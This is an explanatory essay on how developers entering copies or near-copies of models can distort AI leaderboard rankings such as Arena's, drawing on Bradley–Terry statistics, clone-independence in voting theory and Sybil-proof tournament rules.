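A small gain in rank at the top can still be valuable. In the earlier example, five copies triple the weaker developer's chance of beating its rival but improve its average rank by only 0.16 of a place. In the middle of the board, a gain of seven places has no payoff under the paper's definition unless the model also tops some narrower board. Hays and colleagues report how many places developers gained but not how often a copy changed which developer came first, so their simulations don't directly measure the reward in their theorem.

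### Why one or two points can be worth several places

Many models in the upper middle of the board have almost the same score. In a mid-November 2026 table from Arena, the 15 entries from 33rd to 47th place all scored between 1,473 and 1,476. Three extra points would have lifted the 47th entry past at least 11 others. The same gain would not have moved the third-placed entry up, because it had 1,511 points and the second had 1,522.

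Most entries in the crowded stretch had intervals of about ±4, or a standard error of 2 points. On average, the better of two copies scores 0.56 standard errors above a single entry, which is 1.1 points here. The best of six (the original and five copies) scores 2.5 points above a single entry. This part of the table has two to four entries per point, depending on how wide a stretch one counts, so one extra copy gains roughly two to four places and five extra copies gain roughly five to nine. On a category board with a third as many votes, the standard error and the gain in points are both about 1.7 times as large.

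Meta's two Llama 3.1 405B entries show the same crowding with real votes. On Arena's board of 18 November, they were three places apart, with scores of 1,336 and 1,334. Two equally good entries with intervals of ±4 would differ by 2.3 points on average, so luck alone could easily explain the two-point gap.

### What the model leaves out

The simulated votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but real votes may not. In the closest live test, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which finished with four other models between them. That result fits the simulations, but it comes from only one pair.

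Real entries also have very unequal numbers of votes. In the mid-November table, the counts ranged from 819 to 194,909. The leader had 4,273 votes, or about ten per opponent, compared with a board average of about 102 per pair. A new copy starts with few votes and a wide confidence interval, so luck can affect its score more in its first weeks than in the simulations.

Scores are noisier still on small category boards. On one, the leader scored 1,564, with an interval of ±25, based on 605 votes. With that much noise, the better of two copies would score about 7 points higher on average than a single entry.

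In the model, every copy adds its own votes to the total. To give one more entry 102 votes against each of 427 opponents, Arena would need about 43,600 votes. The text board's total grew by about 50,000 between 18 and 22 November, so one copy would use up roughly three and a half days of voting. If the number of votes is limited, each copy leaves fewer for everyone else, which makes all the scores noisier and increases the benefit of entering more copies.

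Ties would weaken the incentive to enter copies, because a developer whose model already shares first place has less reason to enter a copy that might score a few points higher by luck. Hays and colleagues assume that every entry gets its own rank, as in Arena's main column today. On an earlier LMArena overview page, four models with scores from 1,441 to 1,451 shared first place.

Copies are free in the calculation, but a developer has to release and support each one it enters publicly. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, accepted a model on the public board only if outsiders could download its weights, reach it through a public API or use it as a service. In the example with 19,000 votes per entry, the second copy adds 5.6 percentage points to the chance of beating the rival, and the fifth adds 2.9. A developer that pays for each copy would therefore stop when the gain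 from another is no longer worth the cost.

Hays and colleagues also assume that all entries arrive at once. On a live leaderboard, a developer could watch how one copy performs before deciding whether to add another. The paper leaves that case to future work.

### Similar entries on Arena's board

Arena's public board already has many closely related entries, often for ordinary reasons. It lists a model's reasoning settings separately. According to Arena's changelog, the High and Max settings of Claude Opus 5 joined the text board on the same day in July 2026. In September 2025, Arena listed versions of ByteDance's image model Seedream 4 separately because different companies hosted them. Nine days later, it announced a filter to discard the rare battles in which a model had faced itself. These had occurred when the site briefly served one model through two connections.

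Dated versions of a model also get their own entries. The text board has six versions of Amazon's experimental Nova chat model, dated from October 2025 to February 2026. Their scores rise with each version, from about 1,346 to 1,427, which looks like a model improving over time. The older versions add nothing to Amazon's chance of first place, because none of them could plausibly outscore the newest one by luck.

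A second entry gives a developer a useful second chance at a lucky high score only if the two entries' true scores are close. The two Claude Opus 4.6 entries are probably too far apart, since their scores differ by 7 points and each has an interval of about ±3. If the true difference is 7 points, the weaker entry would finish ahead less than once in 1,000 times.

Other entries are much closer together. On 22 November, six Anthropic entries scored between 1,501 and 1,507. They include different models, such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, and nothing on the board suggests that any of them is a copy. If all six were equally good, the highest score would be about 3 points too high on average. A developer with several comparable models therefore gets this advantage without copying anything, and Hays and colleagues regard entering each distinct model once as honest behaviour. Anthropic had 14 of the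 top 50 entries in mid-November and Google had 11. A wide product range would explain those numbers just as well as a deliberate strategy would.

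## Which voting rules ignore copies, and is Bradley–Terry one of them?

In the cases so far, every vote followed the Bradley–Terry model, so extra entries helped only through luck. Some voting rules reward copies even when there are unlimited votes and luck plays no part. Voting theorists have a test that identifies these rules, and Bradley–Terry fitting fails it when voters have different tastes.

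### The test for copies

In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's voters all preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 in a two-way race.

His class used plurality, where the candidate with the most first-choice votes wins. Similar candidates hurt each other under this rule because they split the vote.

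Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one of them never changes whether one of the group wins or whether a given outsider wins. Clones need not be equally good, since every voter may prefer the same one, so the definition covers some near-copies as well as exact copies.

The Borda count also fails the test, but unlike under plurality, adding a copy can help the original win. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose three voters rank A over B and two rank B over A, so A wins by 3 points to 2. If B's developer adds B′, which everyone ranks just below B, then B wins with 7 points to A's 6.

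| Ballots | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters: A, B, B′ | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 voters: B, B′, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins by 7 points to 6, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B. The new entry gives B a point from all five voters but A a point from only three.

### Which rules pass

| Rule | How it chooses a winner | Independent of clones? |
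|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first choices | No |
| Borda | Most points, as above | No |
| Copeland | Most head-to-head wins minus losses | No |
| Instant runoff | Repeatedly drops the candidate with the fewest first choices | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts head-to-head results from the largest margin down, skipping any that would complete a cycle | Yes, with a suitable tie-break |
| Schulze | Compares the strongest chains of head-to-head wins between candidates | Yes |
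| Uncovered set | Drops X if some Y beats X and everyone X beats | Yes, though several candidates may remain |
| Maximal lotteries | Draws the winner using probabilities computed from the margins | Yes |

Tideman worked through plurality, Borda and instant runoff. Instant runoff passes because the votes of an eliminated clone go to the remaining clones.

*Split Cycle* (2020), a paper on a newer voting rule, credits Tideman with the Copeland result too. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each has one win and one loss, so all three tie. If a copy of A enters and voters rank it just below A, then A and C each gain a win and B gains a loss, so B is no longer tied for first.

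Tideman introduced ranked pairs in the same 1987 paper, but his proof that it passes didn't cover certain ties. In *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (1989), Zavist and Tideman removed this exception by adding a tie-breaking rule. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) lists Schulze's method among the later rules that pass.

If there are no head-to-head ties, the uncovered set passes because all clones have the same result against any given outsider. If one clone is grounds for dropping an outsider, so is every other clone. Removing all but one clone therefore doesn't change which outsiders are dropped.

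### Choosing the right copy

Independence of clones doesn't determine which clone should win. Laffond, Lainé and Laslier proposed a stricter property, composition-consistency, in 1996. *Cloning in Elections* explains it with projects that each come in several variants. A composition-consistent rule must pick the best variant of the best project, whether it chooses the project first and then its variant or compares all the variants at once.

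Instant runoff fails this stricter test. Suppose a developer enters A1 and A2 against a rival B, and nine people vote:

- Four rank them A1, A2, B.
- Two rank them A2, A1, B.
- Three rank them B, A2, A1.

A2 has the fewest first choices, so it is eliminated first. Its two votes move to A1, which then beats B by 6 to 3. The right developer wins, but with the wrong model, because five of the nine voters prefer A2 to A1. That error matters to someone using a leaderboard to choose a model.

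Maximal lotteries satisfy the stricter property. They are defined by a game in which two players each secretly name a candidate, and the player whose candidate more voters prefer wins an amount equal to the margin. A maximal lottery gives each candidate a probability, chosen so that a player who names candidates with those probabilities won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Adding a copy of a candidate only gives an existing move a second name, so the total probability of the candidate and its copies stays the same. A candidate that beats every other head to head (a Condorcet winner) gets a probability of 1.

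*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that this is the only rule that satisfies both composition-consistency and population-consistency. Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters produce the same result, combining their ballots produces it too. No deterministic rule satisfies both properties. The original proof used fractions of the electorate rather than individual voters, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends it to finite numbers of voters.

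An arena would have to accept one of two drawbacks. It could choose first place at random when there is no clear winner, or it could use a rule that can rank the same model first in two separate batches of votes but a different model first when the batches are combined.

### Losing entries that are not copies

Even under a clone-independent rule, a losing entry that isn't a clone of another can change who wins. In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) considered voting rules that elect any candidate whom all voters put first. They proved that a losing candidate can sometimes change the winner by withdrawing under every such rule except a dictatorship, where one voter's ranking decides everything.

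An example based on the 1998 draft by Dutta and colleagues shows how a losing candidate can change who wins. Three voters rank three candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A and B face each other first, and the winner then faces C. If everyone votes sincerely, A beats B and then loses to C. If A withdraws, B faces C and wins. A developer that owned both A and B would win only by keeping A out.

The theorem assumes at least three candidates, no ties in voters' rankings, and a rule that names one winner without using chance. Eraslan and McLennan's *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures* extended the analysis to several winners and tied preferences. Rules that use chance need separate treatment. One is Randomized Death Match, a tournament rule that repeatedly picks two remaining entries at random and removes the loser of their match.

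The theorem also requires the rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, including cycles like the one above, and this is the assumption that matters most for arenas. If there is always a Condorcet winner, a rule that elects it keeps the same winner when a losing candidate leaves, because that winner still beats everyone who remains. In the Bradley–Terry model, the entry with the highest quality beats every other entry more than half the time. The impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to an arena whose voters follow that model exactly and cast unlimited votes.

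### Bradley–Terry gives the same order as Borda

Arena's voters never rank all the models, so the closest equivalent of an entry's Borda score is the sum of its win rates against all its opponents. If every pair of entries has the same number of votes, ranking by this sum gives the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit. Hays and colleagues include a proof of this result, which comes from earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

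The proof starts from the condition that a maximum-likelihood fit must meet. For each entry j with fitted quality R_j,

sum of j's observed win rates = sum over opponents k of 1 / (1 + exp(R_k − R_j))

If the fit gives A a higher quality than B, it also gives A a better chance than B against every other opponent, and a better than even chance against B. The right-hand side is therefore larger for A, so A's observed total must be larger too. The same argument with A and B swapped covers the opposite case.

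If pairs have unequal numbers of votes, the two orders can differ. Arena reweights votes, which should bring its fit closer to the equal case.

Copies don't always distort a Bradley–Terry leaderboard, even though Borda fails the clone test. When votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, one set of scores fits the true win rates of all entries, including copies, so a copy can gain an advantage only through sampling noise.

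The problem arises when voters' tastes differ, for example when some prefer short answers and others detailed ones. The combined votes may then not fit any single set of quality scores.

### Copies that win without luck

Suppose three developers each enter one model, and unlimited votes give these exact win rates:

- A beats B in 60% of battles.
- A beats C in 55%.
- B beats C in 90%.

Four groups of voters could produce these figures. Half rank the models A-B-C, 35% rank them B-C-A, 10% rank them C-A-B, and 5% rank them B-A-C. No Bradley–Terry model fits, because A beating B 60% of the time and B beating C 90% of the time would imply that A beats C about 93% of the time, and A beats C only 55% of the time.

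A's total win rate is 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15. B's is 0.40 + 0.90 = 1.30, so B leads even though A beats both rivals. A's developer now enters exact copies of A. The last column gives the lead from a Bradley–Terry fit, in Arena's points.

| Entries | Total for each A | Total for B | Fitted lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.15 | 1.30 | B by 37 |
| One more copy of A | 1.65 | 1.70 | B by 9 |
| Two more copies of A | 2.15 | 2.10 | A by 7 |

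Each copy of A adds 0.5 to A's total, because A wins half its battles against an identical model, and 0.4 to B's total, because B wins 40% of its battles against A. An exact copy therefore helps a model gain on a rival only if the model already beats that rival head to head. If B's developer copied B, each copy would add 0.5 to B's total and 0.6 to A's.

With unlimited votes, adding exact copies of a model can never lift it above a rival that beats it head-to-head. In this example, the copies move the Condorcet winner into first place, so a reader who cares about head-to-head results might prefer the manipulated ranking.

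Near-copies don't have the same limit. A near-copy helps the original model against a rival whenever the original beats the near-copy more often than the rival does. Suppose A's developer adds a version of A with slightly worse formatting. Voters who compare the two notice little besides the formatting, so A wins 65% of those battles. B beats the new version 41% of the time, almost the same as its win rate against A. A's total rises to 1.80 and B's to 1.71, so one near-copy helps A more than two exact copies would. These figures are illustrative, but the same thing happens in the Borda example, where B′ lifts B above a rival that most voters prefer to B.

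Copying one model can also decide which of two others ranks higher. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three types of voter, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. Each type's votes follow a Bradley–Terry model, but the types disagree about which of three options is best. The totals in the table leave out the 0.5 for an option against itself.

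| Option | Total before copying C | Total after copying C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| C | 0.91 | 1.41 |

Adding an exact copy of C moves first place from A to B, because B beats C 64% of the time and A beats C only 45% of the time. C still finishes last, so C's developer benefits only if it also owns B.

Copies can distort predicted win rates as well as ranks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which applies voting rules to AI agents, gives an example where A beats B and B beats C. Adding copies of B makes an Elo rating mispredict how often A beats C, although neither A nor C has changed.

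### Giving similar entries less weight

Procaccia and colleagues studied how developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a model fitted to those comparisons gives each answer a score called a reward. Many of the answers are nearly identical, so the researchers wanted a method in which adding another similar answer barely changes the rewards. They prove that the standard method, a Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty on extreme scores, lacks this property.

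Their remedy is to weight each answer by how different it is from the others. They place every answer in a space of measurable features. An answer's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other answer. The fit then multiplies each comparison by the weights of its two answers.

In their illustration, the space is a square with answers at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth answer is then added close to one of the answers with weight 0.375. The old answer's weight falls to 0.025 and the new one gets 0.395, while the other two weights fall from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. The pair's combined weight is now 0.42, up from 0.375, so the correction isn't exact at this distance. The theorem guarantees that the change in rewards becomes as small as one likes if the new answer is close enough to an old one.

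They also tried the method on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and simulate voters who differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. When the researchers added near-copies to the data, the top-ranked topic under the standard fit changed from romance to art, while the weighted fit's average rewards stayed roughly the same.

If A and its two copies in the earlier example share the weight of one entry, B keeps its original 37-point lead. The method preserves the ranking the fit would give without copies, even when the top-ranked model loses to another head to head.

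An arena would need a reliable measure of how similar two models are. The guarantee also depends on voters valuing answers with similar features about equally, and on the measured win rates matching the true ones. The platform has to choose which features to compare. If it chose writing style, a developer could give each copy a different tone and recover much of the lost weight. The method suits a platform that already knows which entries are alike, but Hays and colleagues assume that arenas don't know this.

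### Ratings that ignore copies

Nash averaging, introduced by Balduzzi and colleagues in 2018, needs no measure of similarity. It uses the same kind of game as maximal lotteries, finding the best mix of entries to play and rating each entry by its average result against that mix. If several mixes are equally good, it uses the most even one. A copy and its original split the original's share of the mix, so adding the copy changes nobody's rating.

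The drawback is that entries outside the mix have no influence on the ratings. In the earlier example, A beats both rivals, so the mix contains only A. Nash averaging then rates A at 0.50, C at 0.45 and B at 0.40. C ranks second even though B beats it in 90% of battles. That might be acceptable for choosing a winner, but it would be a strange way to rank 427 models.

Nash averaging also works only for two-sided contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed that limit. It treats an evaluation as a three-player game. Two players each choose a model and try to beat the other, while the third chooses a task that separates the two models as much as possible.

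The method chooses a joint plan for all three players and rates each model by how much a player would gain by abandoning the plan and always choosing that model. It chooses the plan that makes the largest such gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings that determine that limit, and repeats the process for the remaining ratings. A copy only repeats an existing constraint, so the ratings stay the same. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings always exist and are unique, and that a model at least as good as another in every situation never gets a lower rating.

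Marris and colleagues applied the method to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Four models tied for first place, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They consider the tie reasonable because the models were strong on different tasks.

Arena's votes don't suit this method because it needs results for all the models, and each prompt compares only two. The calculation would also be large, because with 427 models and 18 tasks, the plan has to assign a probability to about 3.3 million combinations.

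These guarantees cover exact copies. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a similar game-based rating with near-copies of prompts. That rating changed gradually, even with 1,000 adversarial prompts added, while Elo scores became increasingly skewed. The result is encouraging, but the test used near-copies of prompts, not of models.

### When the copies are not quite clones

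Tideman's definition requires every voter to rank the clones next to each other, so two candidates stop counting as clones if even one voter ranks someone else between them. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who do this. He then asks whether at least one of the two can be removed without changing the result, counting a win by either of them as the same result. With four or more candidates, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze can all fail this test, however small that share is.

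His example for ranked pairs also shows how a developer could benefit. With 2,026 voters, only 13 put another candidate between A and B, which is 0.6%. The head-to-head margins are:

| Result | Margin in votes |
|---|---|
| A beats B | 2,006 |
| B beats C | 12 |
| C beats A | 8 |
| A beats D | 4 |
| D beats B | 2 |
| C and D | Tie |

Ranked pairs accepts A's win over B and then B's win over C. It skips C's win over A, which would complete a cycle, so A wins the election. Without B, nothing blocks C's win over A, so C comes first. Without A, D comes first. A developer that owns A and B therefore wins only if it enters both. Schulze's method gives the same three results.

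Delemazure shows that some rules pass his test in simpler contests. With three candidates and a single winner, ranked pairs and Schulze always pass, and instant runoff passes if no more than a third of voters rank the third candidate between the pair. With any number of candidates, ranked pairs and Schulze pass whenever there is a Condorcet winner. He leaves open whether any sensible rule passes in general with four or more candidates.

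In real elections, exact clones seem to be rare and near-clones common. None of the 1,070 Scottish local elections he studied had a pair of perfect clones, even though parties often ran several candidates. In the average election, 24% of voters separated the closest pair. Among the 664 pairs that at most 20% of voters separated, 99.4% belonged to the same party. Across the Scottish elections, figure-skating results and small deliberation groups he examined, the closer a pair was to being clones, the less likely it was that removing one would change the winner. This pattern was stronger under the clone-independent rules, so their guarantee for perfect clones seems to have some value for near-clones too.

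An arena is a harder setting because it measures each head-to-head result from a limited number of votes. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) simulated ranking methods that learn from a growing sample of results. Adding eight clones to a group of eight agents generally increased errors in ranking the original eight, particularly in the top three places. Arena's text board has only about 102 votes per pair, and some leading models are almost level, so chance can easily reverse a head-to-head result and create a cycle, even if the true win rates have a Condorcet winner.

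## What does a Sybil-proof tournament rule guarantee?

A tournament rule picks a winner from the results of all head-to-head matches, sometimes using chance, and doesn't need complete ballots. One such rule, Randomized Death Match, repeatedly draws a match at random and removes the loser until one entry is left. *Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match* (Dinev and Weinberg, 2023) proves that entering enough copies lowers a developer's chance of winning under this rule, though the first extra copy doesn't always lower it.

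### The setting

Ding and Weinberg (2021) introduced the rule in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* to discourage match-fixing. Their example was a company that sponsors two e-sports teams and wants either one to win the prize. Dinev and Weinberg extended the analysis to three colluding teams, then asked what happens if one team enters several copies of itself.

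In their setting, every pair of entries has one fixed result, with no ties. A developer starts with one entry, u, and adds copies until it has m entries in total, counting the original. Three conditions apply:

- Each copy beats exactly the same outsiders as u.
- The results between outsiders stay as they were.
- The developer decides who wins each match between two of its copies.

The developer wants any one of its copies to win, as in the model of Hays and colleagues.

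### Fixing matches between copies gains nothing

By Theorem 5.2, the developer cannot change its total chance of winning by choosing the results of matches between its copies. When two copies meet, one is eliminated. Whichever copy loses, the outsiders face one fewer copy and have the same results against those that remain. Dinev and Weinberg apply this argument to every possible first match and then to the smaller tournament that follows. They find that each outsider's chance of winning depends on the number of copies but not on the results between them, so the copies' combined chance does not depend on those results either.

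Two different entries can do better by fixing the match between them. Suppose u beats a, a beats b, and b beats u. By symmetry, each wins the tournament a third of the time, so u and b have a combined chance of 2/3. If b deliberately loses to u, then u is undefeated and certain to win under any rule that always picks an undefeated entry, so the pair gains 1/3. No such rule can keep the largest possible gain for a pair below 1/3, because in any cycle like this some pair starts with a combined chance of at most 2/3 and can raise it to 1 in the same way.

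### With many copies, the chance of winning tends to zero

Theorem 5.3 shows that, unless the copied model u is a Condorcet winner, the chance that any copy wins tends to zero as the number of copies m grows, whatever the results between the copies. Dinev and Weinberg call a rule with this property asymptotically strongly Sybil-proof.

If one entry is undefeated, copies make no difference. If that entry is u, no outsider can remove the last copy, so a copy always wins. If it is a rival, no copy can remove it. The theorem therefore matters only when the results contain a cycle, such as the one between u, a and b.

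With m copies of u in that cycle, there are m + 2 entries and (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 equally likely first matches.

| First match | Number of such matches | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies | m(m − 1)/2 | One copy leaves |
| A copy and b | m | One copy leaves |
| A copy and a | m | a leaves, and b beats everyone who remains |
| a and b | 1 | b leaves, and a copy must win |

The first two rows add up to m(m + 1)/2 matches. If P(m) is the chance that some copy wins, then

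(m + 1)(m + 2)/2 × P(m) = m(m + 1)/2 × P(m − 1) + 1

The first term on the right is the left-hand side with m reduced by one, so the left-hand side grows by exactly 1 with each copy. It starts at 0 when there are no copies, so it equals m, which gives

P(m) = 2m / ((m + 1)(m + 2))

The same steps give b's chance of winning. For b, m of the possible first matches lead to certain victory instead of one, so going from m − 1 to m adds m to the left-hand side, which totals 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2. Dividing by the number of possible first matches gives b a chance of m/(m + 2). The rest of the probability goes to a.

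| Copies of u | Some copy wins | b wins | a wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3/10 | 3/5 | 1/10 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 2/3 | 1/15 |
| 10 | 5/33 | 5/6 | 1/66 |

Dinev and Weinberg's own figures confirm the row for two copies. In a four-entry tournament with the same structure, they calculate that the copy that beats the other has a 5/18 chance of winning the tournament and the other has a 1/18 chance, for a total of 1/3. Reversing the result of the match between the copies would swap their chances and leave the total unchanged, as Theorem 5.2 requires.

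The second copy doesn't help u's developer, but it raises b's chance from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowers a's by the same amount. Randomized Death Match is therefore not independent of clones, since copies of one entry change the chances of the others. The same rule applies whether the copies are an attack or an ordinary product range. If a developer listed one model at four reasoning settings, all with the same results against rivals, its chance in this cycle would fall from 33% to 27%.

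### Why this happens in larger tournaments

A copy of u can win only after every entry that beats u is eliminated. The copies cannot eliminate those entries. The entries can eliminate each other, but the last one left can lose only to an entry that u beats. The copies eliminate the entries that u beats, so adding more copies removes the only opponents that could have helped them sooner.

The proof is by induction on the number of entries that u beats. If u beats nobody, its copies can never win. Otherwise, suppose the theorem already holds for every tournament in which u beats fewer entries. With many copies, there are about m²/2 possible first matches, which fall into three groups:

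- In most matches, a copy loses, which only reduces m by one.
- In a number of matches roughly proportional to m, an entry that u beats loses. That leaves a tournament already covered by the induction, in which the copies' chance tends to zero.
- In a fixed number of matches, however large m is, an entry that beats u loses. Only these matches can do the copies much good, and their share of the total shrinks like 1/m².

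If we add up these contributions as we did for the three-entry cycle, we find that the copies' chance of winning multiplied by (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 grows more slowly than m², so the chance tends to zero. Dinev and Weinberg prove that the combined chance of the copies and all the entries they beat also tends to zero. With enough copies, the winner therefore almost certainly comes from the entries that beat u.

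### A second copy can still help

The theorem describes a limit, and a small number of copies can raise the developer's chance before it starts to fall. Suppose u beats both a1 and a2, both of them beat b, and b beats u. Let Q(m) be the chance that some copy of u wins. There are now (m + 2)(m + 3)/2 possible first matches:

- m(m + 1)/2 remove a copy.
- 2m + 1 remove a1 or a2, counting the match between them. This leaves the three-entry cycle, where the chance is P(m).
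- 2 remove b, and a copy then wins for certain.

This gives

(m + 2)(m + 3)/2 × Q(m) = m(m + 1)/2 × Q(m − 1) + (2m + 1) × P(m) + 2

Starting from Q(0) = 0, the first three cases are:

- One entry: 6 × Q(1) = 0 + 3 × 1/3 + 2 = 3, so Q(1) = 1/2.
- Two entries: 10 × Q(2) = 3 × 1/2 + 5 × 1/3 + 2 = 31/6, so Q(2) = 31/60.
- Three entries: 15 × Q(3) = 6 × 31/60 + 7 × 3/10 + 2 = 36/5, so Q(3) = 12/25.

One extra copy raises the developer's chance of winning from 50% to 51.7%, and a second extra copy lowers it to 48%. Dinev and Weinberg analyzed the five-entry tournament with one extra copy for their collusion result. They found that the three outsiders win with probability 29/60, which leaves 31/60, or 51.7%, for the two copies.

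Solving the equation for every m gives

Q(m) = 2m(2m² + 7m + 9) / ((m + 1)(m + 2)²(m + 3))

The chance is 27% with ten copies and 4% with 100, so the limit is real but distant.

The gain from a second copy is larger when more entries lose to u and beat b. With ten such entries, one copy of u wins 83.3% of the time and two copies win 88.6%. That gain of about 5 percentage points is the largest a second copy can bring in this family of tournaments. Other tournaments might allow more, and Theorem 5.3 sets no maximum. So a developer considering two or three copies, rather than hundreds, can't tell from the theorem whether they would hurt its chances of winning.

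### Ways around the penalty

Dinev and Weinberg show in Claim 5.5 that copies can escape the penalty by losing on purpose. With nine copies in the three-entry cycle, the chance that one of them wins is 16% if none loses on purpose. Suppose instead that each copy beats every later copy, and all except the first deliberately lose to a. Since every copy already loses to b, the ninth copy then loses to everyone.

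An entry that loses to everyone has no effect on the others' chances, because it can never remove anybody. Without the ninth copy, the eighth loses to everyone who remains, so it has no effect either, and the same is true of each copy down to the second. That leaves only the original cycle, where u again wins a third of the time. The developer has doubled its chance by turning wins into losses, although under this rule no single entry can raise its own chance that way.

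The trick only restores the developer's original chance of finishing first, so it gives no reason to add copies in order to win. But it removes the rule's deterrent for a developer that wants extra entries for another purpose, such as collecting users' prompts. On an arena, the developer could carry out the trick by making the extra entries answer badly.

A developer with two different models can gain more by entering copies. Suppose it owns both u and a, so that one of its models wins two thirds of the time. If it enters a second copy of a, u gains, because u beats a. By the same formulas, the rival b's chance of winning falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and a third copy of a reduces it to 1/10. The developer's chance rises from 2/3 to 5/6 and then to 9/10.

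This doesn't contradict Theorem 5.3, which covers only the combined chance of the copied entry and its copies. Dinev and Weinberg deliberately limit their study to participants that copy themselves, whereas composition-consistency also protects against copies of other entries. Under Randomized Death Match, if u's weights were public, the developer of its rival b could enter two more copies of u and raise b's chance of winning from 1/3 to 3/5.

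The theorems also don't cover near-copies with different results. Suppose the developer of u adds a variant that beats b but loses to a and to u. Neither entry is undefeated, but the developer's chance of winning rises from 1/3 with u alone to 5/9 with both. In an arena, noisy votes can give even exact copies different results.

### A rule that never rewards an extra copy

Dinev and Weinberg prove their Sybil results only for Randomized Death Match. A short argument proves a stronger guarantee for an older rule, Randomized King of the Hill, which Ding and Weinberg also describe. This rule picks one entry at random and compares it with all the others. If none of them beats it, it wins. Otherwise, the rule removes that entry and every entry it beats, then repeats the process with the rest.

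Suppose at least one outsider beats u. The first draw can go three ways:

- If it is a copy of u, every entry that u beats leaves. An entry that beats u always remains, so no copy can win.
- If it is an entry that beats u, all the copies leave at once.
- If it is an entry that u beats, all the copies survive.

The copies can win only after the third kind of draw, and each extra copy makes that draw less likely. The same argument applies to the smaller tournament that follows, unless u is now undefeated, in which case a copy is certain to win, however many there are. An extra copy therefore never raises the developer's chance of winning. In the three-entry cycle, a second copy lowers that chance from 1/3 to 1/4, and in the tournament with a1 and a2, from 1/2 to 2/5.

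This guarantee holds for any number of copies, not only in the limit, but it has similar gaps. A developer that owns both u and a can still raise its chance of winning from 2/3 to 3/4 by entering a second copy of a. The rule also penalizes honest developers with several equivalent entries more than Randomized Death Match does.

Another drawback for a leaderboard is that both rules choose a winner rather than produce a ranking. If one entry is undefeated, its probability of winning is 1 and every other entry's is 0, so the probabilities can't distinguish second place from last.

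### Later work returned to collusion

Research on these tournament rules from 2024 to 2026 has tightened the limits on match-fixing but has not extended the Sybil result. In *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three*, Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup (2024) designed a rule under which three colluding teams can gain at most 1/2, compared with 31/60 under Randomized Death Match. No rule that always picks an undefeated team can lower that limit below 2/5.

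In *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*, Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024) studied how selfish teams must be before they stop gaining from collusion. They measured selfishness with a number λ. A team loses on purpose only if this raises the two colluding teams' combined chance of winning the tournament by more than λ times the chance that the losing team gives up. They proved that no rule that always picks an undefeated team can prevent collusion when λ is below 1, and conjectured that one can when λ = 1.

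*Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness* (Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang, 2025) presents the first rule that works with a fixed λ for any number of teams, which needed λ = 11. *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, 2026) reduces the requirement to λ = 2 with a different rule. It also proves that under Randomized Death Match, two teams can multiply their combined chance of winning by at most 3/2 by fixing their match, which is the best possible limit.

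These results offer little protection against a developer that owns several different models. Such a developer doesn't mind which of its models wins, so its λ is zero, and the impossibility result applies.

Recent work on copies has come mostly from voting theory. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, compare the two properties named in the title as defences against candidates who enter strategically. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proves that, under a modified form of maximal lotteries, copying an entry doesn't change the other entries' probabilities.

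Ding and Weinberg had already relaxed the assumption that match results are certain in 2021, but only for collusion. If no team wins any match with probability above 1/2 + ε, two colluding teams can raise their combined chance of winning the tournament by at most ε/3 + 2ε²/3 under Randomized Death Match. With win rates between 40% and 60%, that limit is 4 percentage points, compared with 33 when every result is certain.

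## Do the guarantees survive noisy votes?

The guarantees survive only in part. The theorems assume that a copy has the same results as its original, but on an arena each copy collects its own votes, so one can score higher by luck. No rule that treats all entries alike can stop a developer from gaining this way. With enough votes, a rule that resists copies does still remove the distortions that would remain even without luck.

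### Where an arena departs from the theorems

| In the theorems | On an arena | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Each match or ballot is fixed | Each result comes from a sample of votes | The weaker entry can win a match |
| Copies have the same results against outsiders | Each copy has its own votes | Each copy is another chance at a lucky result |
| Copies are exact | Many related entries are near-copies | Some guarantees fail for near-copies |
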